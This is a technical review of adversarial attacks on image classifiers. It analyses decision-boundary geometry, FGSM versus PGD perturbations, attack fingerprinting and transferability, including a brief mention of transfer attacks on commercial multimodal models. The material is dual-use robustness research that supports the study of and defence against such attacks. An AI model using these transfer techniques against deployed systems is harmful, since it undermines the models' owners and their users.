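Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and compared the transfer rates. The lowest and highest rates for the same pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. They conclude that two studies could reach conflicting results just by choosing different source images.

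Ordinary sampling error accounts for nearly all of this gap. At a transfer rate of 45%, a random sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 such samples should differ by about 12 points, though two samples chosen at random would usually differ by much less. A gap about this large would appear even if every image were equally likely to transfer, so it isn't evidence that images differ in kind. The evidence for that comes from the comparison by probability ratio, where transfer rates differ by 60 points or more on some pairs of networks.

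### The shape of the boundary

A boundary close to an image can be flat or curved. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) examined the boundary's shape for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the nearest boundary point they could, by straight-line distance, and calculated how much the boundary curves there in every direction. It was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in a few.

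The curved directions were similar for different images. The researchers collected the most curved directions at 100 training images, extracted the ones these images shared, and tested them on LeNet at 1,000 unseen images. At the unseen images, the boundary bent far more in the shared directions than in random ones. The most curved directions looked like small, localized stripe patterns.

These were also the directions in which the networks were easiest to fool. The researchers took the 200 most curved shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured how much of a given change lay within them:

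| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

A value of 1 would mean that the adversarial perturbation lay entirely within the 200 directions. On LeNet, the value was 0.64, so these directions contained about 41% of the perturbation's squared length (0.64²), though they make up only 6.5% of the dimensions. Noise confined to these directions also caused many more errors than noise of the same size outside them.

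*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) explains why it was necessary to test whether images share directions of strong boundary curvature. The plane tangent to the decision boundary can tilt differently at each image, so there is no prior reason for the directions of strong curvature at one image to correspond to those at another.

If all images share the same weak directions, then whether an attack fools the model on a particular image must depend on how far the decision boundary is along those directions, or on how well the gradient at the source image points towards them.

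#### Fifty directions from each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They searched for the smallest change that caused an error, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They also located the boundary along random directions between these.

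The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundary was usually about as close between the 50 directions as along them, but it sometimes receded sharply. They conclude that errors near an image do not lie in isolated pockets or behind sharp spikes in the boundary. Their averages may somewhat understate the distance to the boundary, because they left out random directions that reached the limit of the pixel range before an error. For the ordinarily trained network, at least 40% of the random directions remained.

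An older experiment by Fawzi and colleagues also counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. On an ImageNet network, they looked for paths between pairs of images that the network gave the same label, requiring each path to stay within the region for that label. They found one for every pair they tried, including pairs of an ordinary photograph and an adversarial example. An altered photograph of a cat that the network classifies as a dog thus appears to lie in the same connected region as photographs of real dogs.

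Paiton and colleagues consider earlier estimates of boundary curvature inaccurate, so exact values in older work may be wrong. They checked their own method on simple surfaces with known curvature. Using this method, they too found that the boundary bends more in the directions attacks use than in random directions, so this pattern does not depend on the older method. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. The training method mattered much more than the network's design or accuracy.

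The boundary near a vulnerable image is close to flat in a random direction, but attacks do not move in random directions, so calling it flat without naming the directions is misleading.

#### A flat boundary that both attacks miss

Even a perfectly flat boundary does not guarantee success, because the attacks follow the gradient inside the region and not the boundary itself. Take an image with two pixels, a budget of 1, and the margin

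$$m(a,b) = (1.5 - a - b)\,e^{\,a-b}$$

The exponential factor is always positive, so the boundary is the straight line $a + b = 1.5$. Raising both pixels by 0.75 reaches it and stays within the budget. But at the source image, the slope of the margin is +0.5 for $a$ and −2.5 for $b$, so FGSM lowers $a$, raises $b$, and lands at $(-1, 1)$, where the margin is still +0.20. If PGD starts from the source image, the slopes have the same signs at every step, and it ends at the same point. PGD from a random start succeeds only if $a + b$ begins above 0.5, which happens about 28% of the time.

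The factor changes the scale of the scores as the image moves, and both attacks lower the margin by shrinking that scale instead of approaching the boundary. FGSM works only if the gradient keeps pointing towards the boundary, and a flat boundary does not ensure that.

### The number of directions that cause an error

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular changes of limited size would each fool a network on the same image. They began with linear surfaces. For any set of perpendicular directions, the squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1. If a direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ to succeed, at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can succeed. They prove that this limit can be reached, provided it doesn't exceed the number of dimensions.

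On a linear surface, a change of length $\varepsilon$ reaches a boundary at straight-line distance $r$ if its cosine with the best direction is at least $r/\varepsilon$. The largest number of successful perpendicular directions is therefore

$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^2 \right\rfloor$$

again up to the number of dimensions. Halving the distance quadruples the count. On such a surface, the number of directions adds nothing to the distance; it is the same fact in another unit. It can only become a separate property of an image where the surface curves.

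Tramèr and colleagues then tested changes of length 5 on MNIST, which is about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. Each change was a single step, like FGSM's but without the sign function.

| Networks | Successful directions per image | Directions that also fooled a second network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

For the most vulnerable images, the count on the fully connected network exceeded 200, so by the formula, the distance to the boundary is at most about a fourteenth of the budget. Random mixtures of the successful directions, scaled to length 5, also fooled the fully connected surrogate 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time.

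The formula is only a rough guide to these networks. On a similar fully connected network, the researchers measured an average distance to the boundary of 1.64 along the attack direction, for which the formula would allow only 9 directions. Some of the difference from the average count is expected, because the few images very close to the boundary raise that average a great deal. The researchers also leave open how to find the largest set of such directions under an L-infinity budget, the kind that FGSM and PGD normally use.

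#### Attacks confined to some of the pixels

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues picked a random subset of the pixel values in each image and let PGD change only those. On 10,000 ImageNet images, PGD's success rate dropped significantly only when the subset was smaller than about 10% of all values.

Under an L-infinity budget, PGD's success rate depended almost entirely on the budget multiplied by the share of values it could change. So an attack that can change every value by 4/255 should succeed about as often as one that can change a random tenth of them by 40/255. The same rule held for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

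A linear model predicts this rule. An attack can lower a linear model's margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the pixel values it can change, and a random tenth of the pixel values has, on average, a tenth of the total absolute weight. Godfrey and colleagues see the match as support for the view that networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. They did not test FGSM, and their count of successful attacks includes images that the model already misclassified. Their curves also average over thousands of images, so the surface around an individual image could still be quite curved.

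The experiment makes it unlikely that vulnerability usually depends on a few critical pixels, because a random subset of pixels would often miss them. Vulnerability spread over the whole image also favours FGSM, which changes every pixel and needs only a majority of those changes to help.

#### Larger images

The number of pixels also affects how small a successful change can be. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size. They used three image datasets and four network designs, each with and without several defences. For every network, they measured the distortion (mean squared change per pixel value) that PGD needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

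This distortion fell by a factor of about 6 on one collection and more than 20 on another between the smallest and largest image sizes. These figures compare the most robust network at each size, which was not always the same design. On the food photographs, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at both sizes, and the distortion fell from 0.000316 at 64 pixels to 0.0000568 at 400. The square roots of these values correspond to a typical change per pixel value of 4.5/255 at 64 pixels and 1.9/255 at 400.

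Whether larger images are closer to the decision boundary depends on how distance is measured. A picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, so the straight-line (L2) distance, which combines the changes to all of them, can grow even as the change per pixel shrinks. On the food photographs, it rises from about 2.0 to 5.2. The usual L-infinity budget limits the change per pixel, so larger images should be easier to fool with either attack.

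Some theories derive this trend from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, assuming that the images of a class spread out fairly evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny part of the space, which contradicts this assumption, but they do not settle on a cause. Input dimension can raise the overall level of vulnerability, but it can't explain why some images in a test set are more vulnerable than others, because all the images in the set normally have the same size.

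### Which claims joint success supports

PGD's success on an image proves that a decision boundary lies within the perturbation budget. If FGSM also succeeds, that is evidence that the boundary lies well inside the budget, because FGSM usually needs a larger perturbation than PGD to cross it, at least on the small networks for which Marro and Lombardi calculated exact distances.

The evidence that the surface is straight is much weaker. If the margin stays within $\gamma_m$ of its linear prediction, FGSM must succeed when $m < \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \gamma_m$. Suppose $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ is 10. FGSM will fool an image with a margin of 2 even if the linear prediction is wrong by almost 8, so knowing that both attacks fool this image gives almost no information about curvature. For an image with a margin of 9, FGSM is certain to succeed only if the error is below 1. If both attacks fool that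 image, the surface is probably fairly straight, or it bends in a way that helps FGSM.

The success of both attacks on an image also gives little direct evidence about how many directions cross the decision boundary. The attacks produce at most two successful changes to the image, and these could be nearly identical. The evidence for many such directions comes from separate experiments by Tramèr and colleagues and by Paiton and colleagues. Neither group sorted images by their outcomes under FGSM and PGD.

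A researcher could separate these properties for each image with little compute by reversing randomly chosen signs in FGSM's step and finding the share of reversed signs at which the attack stops working. If the attack withstands many more reversed signs on images in the "both" group than on images in the "only PGD" group with the same minimum perturbation, the surface must matter as well as the distance.

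### Hard training images

Some images may be near a boundary because the images themselves are difficult. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked training images by their average loss over training. For adversarial training, they used the loss on the attacked version of each image. The ranking depended mainly on the image and the attack, and hardly at all on the network's design or the length of training, which suggests that difficulty is largely a property of the image.

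In a linear model, the most difficult images, those with the highest loss, are also the closest to the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adversarial training of such a model leads to the boundary with the widest possible gap between the classes. The images closest to that boundary determine where it lies. In a deep network, an image's loss is less closely related to its distance from the boundary.

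The researchers then trained networks on 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With PGD training on the easiest images, accuracy on attacked test images did not decline as training continued. With the hardest images, it stayed close to chance, even after three times as much training or with other optimizers. FGSM training on hard images did not fail in this way.

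That contrast does not mean images hard under PGD are easy under FGSM. Each ranking used the loss under its own attack, so the two hardest sets may contain different images. The researchers also tested each network with the attack it had trained on, and FGSM is the weaker attack.

Adding hard images to the easier ones improved the results, as long as training stopped early enough. When the network trained on the whole training set, it fitted the easy images first. Later, the loss on the hard images fell quickly, while the error on attacked test images rose.

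Late in training, the network gets better at resisting attacks on hard training images but not on new images. The margins of training images under attack must therefore be growing relative to those of test images, although Liu and colleagues measured losses and error rates rather than distances. As a result, a researcher who attacks training images will find fewer vulnerable ones than a researcher who attacks test images from the same collection.

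Fitting the hard images also seems to make the network more sensitive overall. The researchers estimated an upper limit on how fast each network's output can change as the image changes. After PGD training on the hardest images, this limit was about 39 times as high as after training on the easiest. Because these are upper limits, the real difference in sensitivity may be smaller.

#### Ambiguous and mislabelled pictures

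The easiest images in the ranking by Liu and colleagues are typical views of their class and look much alike. The hardest are varied and unusual, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. This suggests a rival explanation for shared vulnerability: both attacks succeed on an image because its label was already doubtful. If an image could pass for either a cat or a dog, a small change that switches the network's answer doesn't reveal a strange weakness in the network.

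Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of the shared vulnerability of test images. A source image is used only if the network classifies it as labelled. A network can memorize a wrong label in its training data, but on a test image it would have to make the same mistake as the person who labelled it. Ozbulak and colleagues required seven networks to agree with the label, which should have removed most mislabelled images, but the remaining images still differed greatly in how easily their adversarial examples transferred.

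Ambiguity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Seven networks can all classify an ambiguous image correctly by only a small margin. Ozbulak and colleagues also noticed that many of their adversarial examples received a label close in meaning to the original, such as another breed of brown dog. In those cases, the decision boundary may be close to the image because the classes look alike.

Ambiguity can explain only some of the vulnerable images. At a budget of only 4/255, both attacks fooled Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the test images, and people do not find half of CIFAR-10 ambiguous. Ambiguous images may be among the first to be misclassified as the budget grows, but most of those misclassified later must be clear.

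If ambiguity were the main cause, the wrong answers near an image should come mostly from one or two similar classes. Paiton and colleagues recorded the nearest wrong class in each of their 50 directions around each image. Adversarial training made the mix of wrong classes more varied for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships, and the researchers conclude that closeness to a class came to depend less on similarity in meaning. This is only weak evidence against ambiguity as a general explanation for robust networks, because an ambiguous picture might have its look-alike class in the nearest direction and unrelated classes in the other 49.

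## Whether the two attacks make the same change to an image

Even when FGSM and PGD both succeed on an image, their perturbations may point in different directions, produce different wrong answers or disturb different parts of the network. In that case the image has two weaknesses, and a defence that removes one may leave the other.

### One image, two wrong classes

This can happen even if every score is linear. Suppose an image has two pixels, which the attacker changes by $a$ and $b$, with a budget of 1. The correct class always scores 0, and the two wrong classes, B and C, score

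$$f_B = -1.6 + 4a - 1.5b, \qquad f_C = -1 + a + b$$

C scores higher than B at the source image, so it has more weight in the loss gradient. Increasing $b$ raises C's score and lowers B's, and the net effect is a higher loss. FGSM therefore moves to $(1, 1)$, where B scores 0.9 and C scores 1.0, and the model classifies the image as C.

PGD with steps of 0.25 begins the same way. When it reaches $(0.5, 0.5)$, B's score has risen enough relative to C's that raising $b$ further would lower the loss, so PGD starts lowering $b$ instead. One step later, B scores about 1.03 and C scores 0. PGD ends at $(1, -1)$, where B has by far the highest score. Both attacks succeed, but their perturbations are perpendicular and produce different wrong answers.

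### Naming the attack from its perturbation

Several groups have trained networks to identify which attack produced an adversarial example, mostly in the hope of tracing attackers. If a network can do this, the attacks must leave different patterns in the image.

In the most relevant experiment, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023, *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*) attacked a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and kept only the successful examples. They used FGSM, PGD with an L-infinity limit, PGD with an L2 limit, and Square, which makes random changes and uses only the model's outputs. Each attack had four budgets, which were 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 for the L-infinity attacks. A patch attack, which alters only one region of the image, brought the total to 17 attack classes. A second ResNet-50, trained on the perturbations, identified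 the attack and budget correctly 99.4% of the time.

The paper shows how often the network confused one attack with another only as shades of grey, but the overall error rate limits how often it could have mistaken FGSM for PGD. FGSM supplied four of the 17 classes. If the classes were about equal in size, and every error was an FGSM perturbation labelled as PGD, the network would have mislabelled only about 2.6% of FGSM's perturbations.

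*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) used PGD, DeepFool, two versions of C&W and a patch attack, but not FGSM. DeepFool is an iterative attack that tries to take the shortest route across the decision boundary. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compared FGSM with DeepFool and C&W, but left out PGD. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) covered 13 attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, and identified which attack had been used from the altered ImageNet image alone.

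| Study | Classes | Accuracy by guessing | From the altered image | With the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 17 | 6% | 54.8% | 99.4% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6, including unaltered images | 17% | 57.5% | 94.2% |
| Dotter and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 33% | 50–78% | not tested |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 | 8% | 80.1% | not tested |

#### What gives FGSM away

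FGSM moves almost every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$, while PGD moves many values by $\varepsilon$ and others by less. A network could therefore recognize FGSM from the sizes of the changes without using their direction, so high accuracy at telling the two attacks apart does not show that they exploit different weaknesses.

If PGD's perturbation had the same signs as FGSM's everywhere but changed a tenth of the pixel values by only half as much, the two perturbations would point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. They would still be easy to tell apart by the sizes of their changes to individual pixel values.

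Some of the results fit this explanation. Ambati and colleagues' classifier identified FGSM 74.9% of the time at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and 94.5% at 16, where FGSM's uniform changes are easier to see. It mainly confused C&W, DeepFool and NewtonFool, which all make very small changes. The paper does not list BIM and PGD among the main confusions, although the two are nearly the same. The patterns also depended little on the network under attack. A classifier trained on attacks against a ResNet-50 identified 75.4% of new attacks on that network and 73.6% of attacks on a DenseNet-121. If it had relied on the weaknesses of one network, its accuracy should have dropped further.

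Dotter and colleagues grouped the examples by perturbation size to check whether their classifier was responding only to size, but this left too few examples of some attacks in each group to draw a conclusion. On MNIST, their classifier did no better than guessing at telling FGSM budgets of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2 apart. That distinction should be easy, so the training probably failed, and the result is not good evidence against size as the clue.

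A fairer test would replace each perturbation with its signs, multiplied by a common $\varepsilon$, before training the classifier. The classifier could then no longer identify FGSM by the uniform size of its changes, so any remaining success would have to come from which pixels increased and which decreased.

### The angle between the perturbations

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared the directions of FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 networks. He calculated the average cosine between them as a possible sign of gradient masking. The table gives the cosines with each network's accuracy. The accuracies under PGD come from a longer run of 25 smaller steps.

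| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Cosine, 8/255 | Cosine, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Trained with FGSM, robust | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Trained with FGSM, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained with PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
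| Trained with PGD at 16/255 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 0.79 | 0.68 |

In the first row, both attacks succeeded on at least 96% of the images the network had classified correctly. But the average cosine between their changes was only 0.29, an angle of about 73°. Two attacks can fool a network on almost the same images while changing those images in quite different ways.

FGSM can succeed even when the cosine is small. The ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs and the collapsed network had nearly the same cosine, but FGSM fooled the first on more than half of the test images and may have fooled the second on as few as 5%. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so small differences between rows mean little.

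The FGSM and PGD perturbations were most alike on networks that had kept some robustness. Among the published defences that Gomes tested, the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the highest cosine similarity between the two perturbations, 0.77. This fits *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020), which gives curvature as the reason the two directions cannot be identical.

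The cosine was also lower at 16/255 than at 8/255 on every network. Zhao and Bagchi found the same trend on their adapted transformer, though they still considered the similarity high at 4/255 and 8/255. Gomes's figures are better evidence that the budget itself affects the cosine, because he compared budgets on the same network.

#### How far apart two PGD runs are

The angle between FGSM and PGD perturbations is hard to interpret without knowing how much PGD's own perturbations vary between runs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The runs ended with similar losses, but the angles between their perturbations were close to 90°. FGSM and PGD perturbations can therefore be nearly perpendicular without differing more in direction than those from two PGD runs.

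This comparison may not hold for adversarially trained networks. A cosine of 0.72 puts PGD's perturbation about 44° from FGSM's. If two PGD perturbations were each at that angle from FGSM's, and their components perpendicular to it were unrelated, they would be about 59° apart, not 90°. Restarting PGD on the same network with the same budget would give a more reliable baseline.

#### Which pixels disagree

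If both attacks move every pixel value by the full budget, the cosine equals $1 - 2d$, where $d$ is the share of values that move in opposite directions. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports this share for FGSM and ten-step PGD on a network trained with FGSM. The attacks moved 17.6% of the values in opposite directions one epoch before catastrophic overfitting and 48.5% one epoch after it, close to the 50% expected by chance. The corresponding cosines, 0.65 and 0.03, are close to those Gomes found for robust and collapsed FGSM-trained networks.

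These disagreements matter less where a pixel barely affects the loss, because an attack then loses little by moving it the wrong way. The method in *ZeroGrad* leaves the pixel values with the smallest gradients unchanged. When it left out the lowest 40%, the disagreement before the collapse fell from 17.6% to 6.5% of all values. So the attacks had disagreed on about 28% of the values with small gradients and 11% of the rest. The ordinary cosine gives all of FGSM's pixels equal weight, so it exaggerates the difference between the attacks when they disagree mostly on values with small gradients. After the collapse, they also disagreed on about 48% of the values with larger gradients, and those disagreements can't be discounted in this way.

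The figure from before the collapse also helps explain how FGSM can succeed with an imperfect direction. If PGD's signs were right, about 82% of FGSM's were too. By the earlier formula for spare budget, that is enough when the minimum perturbation is less than about 65% of the budget. FGSM could probably succeed somewhat above that threshold, because its wrong signs here fell mostly on pixels of below-average importance.

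### A shared part hidden by noise

Perturbations that look unrelated may still share a pattern. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such patterns by averaging perturbations of the same image over many networks. They reasoned that noise specific to each network would cancel out and any shared pattern would remain.

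One study compared BIM, C&W and DeepFool on 200 ImageNet images, counting only the pixels inside the outline of the main object. On a single ResNet-50, the average cosine similarities between the attacks' perturbations ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. After averaging over 270 networks, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.58.

The averaged perturbations often resembled the object with its contrast reversed, so adding them made its features fainter. People who saw only the averaged BIM perturbations, made from slightly noisy copies of each image, chose the right class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases. On four test networks, the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline reduced average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while the part outside reduced it only to between 61% and 69%.

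BIM is PGD without the random start, so PGD's perturbations probably contain this shared pattern too. The comparison did not include FGSM, which uses the same gradient as BIM's first step. FGSM's and BIM's perturbations therefore likely have a part in common, but how much of FGSM's perturbation that part makes up is unknown. The higher cosines also describe an average over 270 networks, so on any one network, most of each perturbation could still be specific to the attack.

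### Agreement on the wrong class

The wrong class that a classifier assigns to an attacked image is easier to compare than the perturbation, and it shows which decision boundary the attack crossed. Nicholson and Emanuele recorded the wrong classes that PGD and Square produced under L-infinity limits, to rule out that their network was recognizing attacks by those classes instead of by the pattern of the perturbation.

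The distributions of wrong classes were similar for both attacks and across budgets. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the same wrong class was the most common in every case they show. Square doesn't use gradients, so the agreement suggests the model's decision boundaries largely determine the wrong class, whichever attack is used. FGSM might therefore produce similar wrong classes, but they do not report its distribution.

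Two attacks can produce similar distributions of wrong classes without producing the same wrong class on each image. If each attack caused half the tench images to be classified as one wrong class and the other half as another, the distributions would be identical even if the attacks produced different classes on every image. A proper comparison would measure how often FGSM and PGD produce the same wrong class on images where both succeed. It would also correct for chance, since two attacks will often produce the same class by coincidence when one wrong class is very common.

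### Effects inside the network

Two perturbations that change pixels differently can have the same effect on a network, because its early layers may turn them into the same features. Two perturbations that lead to the same wrong class may also do so through different features.

Souri and colleagues examined which parts of a network each attack affects. They measured how strongly each filter's weights influenced the loss on the altered image, compared with that filter's usual influence. On CIFAR-10, PGD, the L2 version of C&W and the patch attack mostly affected the final layers. DeepFool affected the earlier layers more, and the L-infinity version of C&W affected almost all layers.

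These differences may partly reflect how far each attack pushes the image past the decision boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the model's answer has changed, while DeepFool stops soon after the image crosses the boundary. Because the measure depends on the gradient of the loss, two attacks that moved the image in the same direction but by different amounts could get different profiles. FGSM and PGD might also differ for this reason, since PGD usually reaches a higher loss.

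A better test would compare activations, the outputs of the network's internal units. For each image on which both attacks fool the network, a researcher could subtract the original image's activations from those of each altered image, then find the cosine between the two differences at every layer. Comparing two PGD runs from different random starts in the same way would give a baseline. If the changes made by FGSM and PGD were nearly perpendicular in the pixels but as similar as those from two PGD runs in the later layers, the attacks would probably be exploiting the same weakness.

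## Whether examples that succeed on one model fool others

An image altered to fool one network can also fool another whose gradients the attacker never used. In the first comparisons, FGSM fooled other networks more often than its many-step versions did, although it was weaker against the surrogate model. Later work has shown that this result depends heavily on the conditions.

### One step against many

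In an early test, reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used four ImageNet networks of similar design: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random initial weights, a third with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. They used each network to alter 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, and tested the altered images on the other three. BIM, which is PGD without the random start, took 20 steps of size 1. Another iterative attack pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

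| Attack | Surrogate's errors, all images | Targets' errors, all images | Targets' errors, only examples that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 45–55% | 47–59% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 40–51% | 30–46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100% | 27–35% | 9–15% |

The more often an attack fooled the surrogate, the less often its successful examples fooled other models. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's weights, though they did not test this. On this account, each extra step exploits finer details of the surrogate's loss surface, which another network may not share.

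The size of FGSM's lead over BIM depends on which examples are counted. Among examples that fooled the surrogate, the average transfer rate was 54% for FGSM and 39% for BIM. Over all images, the targets' average error rates were 51% and 46%. The first comparison probably favours FGSM because it uses different source images for each attack. BIM fooled the surrogate on more images, and any network is likely to be harder to fool on the additional ones. A fair comparison would use only the images on which both attacks succeeded, but the published figures don't separate those images from the rest.

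FGSM still led under a stricter test, which required the correct class to drop out of the target's five best guesses. It caused errors on 22–30% of all images, compared with 13–19% for BIM, so counting alone does not explain its lead.

A larger budget also helped every attack to transfer. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased the number of examples that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, but it increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%.

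### Momentum and varied inputs

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* varied the number of steps directly. On an Inception v3 surrogate, going from one step to ten gradually lowered BIM's success on other networks. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, kept its success rate high. Its running total of gradients is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}$$

and each step follows the sign of $g_{t+1}$. With $\mu = 1$, the setting in that experiment, every past gradient keeps its full weight. Entries that switch sign from step to step tend to cancel, while those that keep their sign add up. With a single step, MI-FGSM is the same as FGSM.

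Another approach varies the image while computing the gradient. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that transfer improves as the attack applies these changes more often, though white-box success falls slightly. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) found that rotating the image by even 1° improved transfer for most attacks on one standard set of photographs, but not on CIFAR-10.

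Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style images on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and usually ten steps. The table gives success rates for a few of the attacks. The last column is the average rate across the seven other undefended networks, four of which were transformers.

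| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Swin transformer | Average of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 28.5% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 96.5% |

MEF uses gradients from nearby points to find a region where the loss stays high, and OPS combines many transformations of the input with random perturbations. Both fool the surrogate almost every time and still transfer far better than FGSM, so high white-box success does not have to reduce transfer. The trade-off that Kurakin and colleagues saw still holds for plain iteration in this test.

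FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate used to generate the examples. At least 5% of the examples must have caused an error on VGG-16 without fooling ResNet-50, although VGG-16 may have misclassified some of those images before the attack.

#### The size of the perturbation

Overfitting may not be the only reason BIM transfers poorly. In the benchmark, BIM and FGSM could both change each pixel by up to 16/255, but BIM used less of this budget. It took ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel reached the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. A pixel that moved up seven times and down three times ended only 6.4/255 from its original value. FGSM moved almost every pixel by the full 16/255.

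Momentum keeps the sign of each pixel's update steadier between steps, so it should also bring more pixels to the limit. Part of its advantage over BIM could therefore come from larger changes rather than a better direction. In the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attack that resizes its inputs transferred better when each step was as long as the whole budget, which fits this idea. A direct test would set every pixel's change to the full budget, keep its sign, and compare the attacks again.

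#### More steps

Several experiments contradict the rule that more steps mean worse transfer. In *LGV* (2022), the transfer rate of BIM from one ordinarily trained surrogate levelled off at its maximum around 50 steps on all eight targets. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) combined momentum with varied inputs and found that 50 steps raised success on undefended networks by an average of 6.9% over ten steps. On defended networks, success could rise and then fall as the number of steps grew. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trained a surrogate to produce transferable examples, and with it a many-step attack clearly transferred better than a single-step one.

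The benefit of extra steps depends on the rest of the attack. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target model chooses a particular wrong class. When examples made on a ResNet-50 were tested on an Inception v3, plain iteration succeeded on at most 0.2% of images, whether it took 10 steps or 400. The success rate of an attack that combined random resizing with a search for flat regions of the loss rose from 0.2% at 10 steps to 10.1% at 400.

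These results make the usual limit of ten steps look arbitrary. *SoK* (2023), a study of mistakes in testing such attacks, recommends running each attack until its success rate stops rising. Most of its 20 attacks improved with more steps, but some did not, and an attacker without access to the target cannot know the best stopping point. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 200 steps for most attacks without momentum and ten for those with it, because the momentum attacks got worse with more steps. The original momentum experiment showed the opposite pattern.

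A recent test outside image classification also found a plateau. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacked six commercial models that take both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then dipped to 82.5% at 400 and returned to 84.5% at 500. The test used 100 image pairs per model, so the small differences after 300 steps are weak evidence of a decline.

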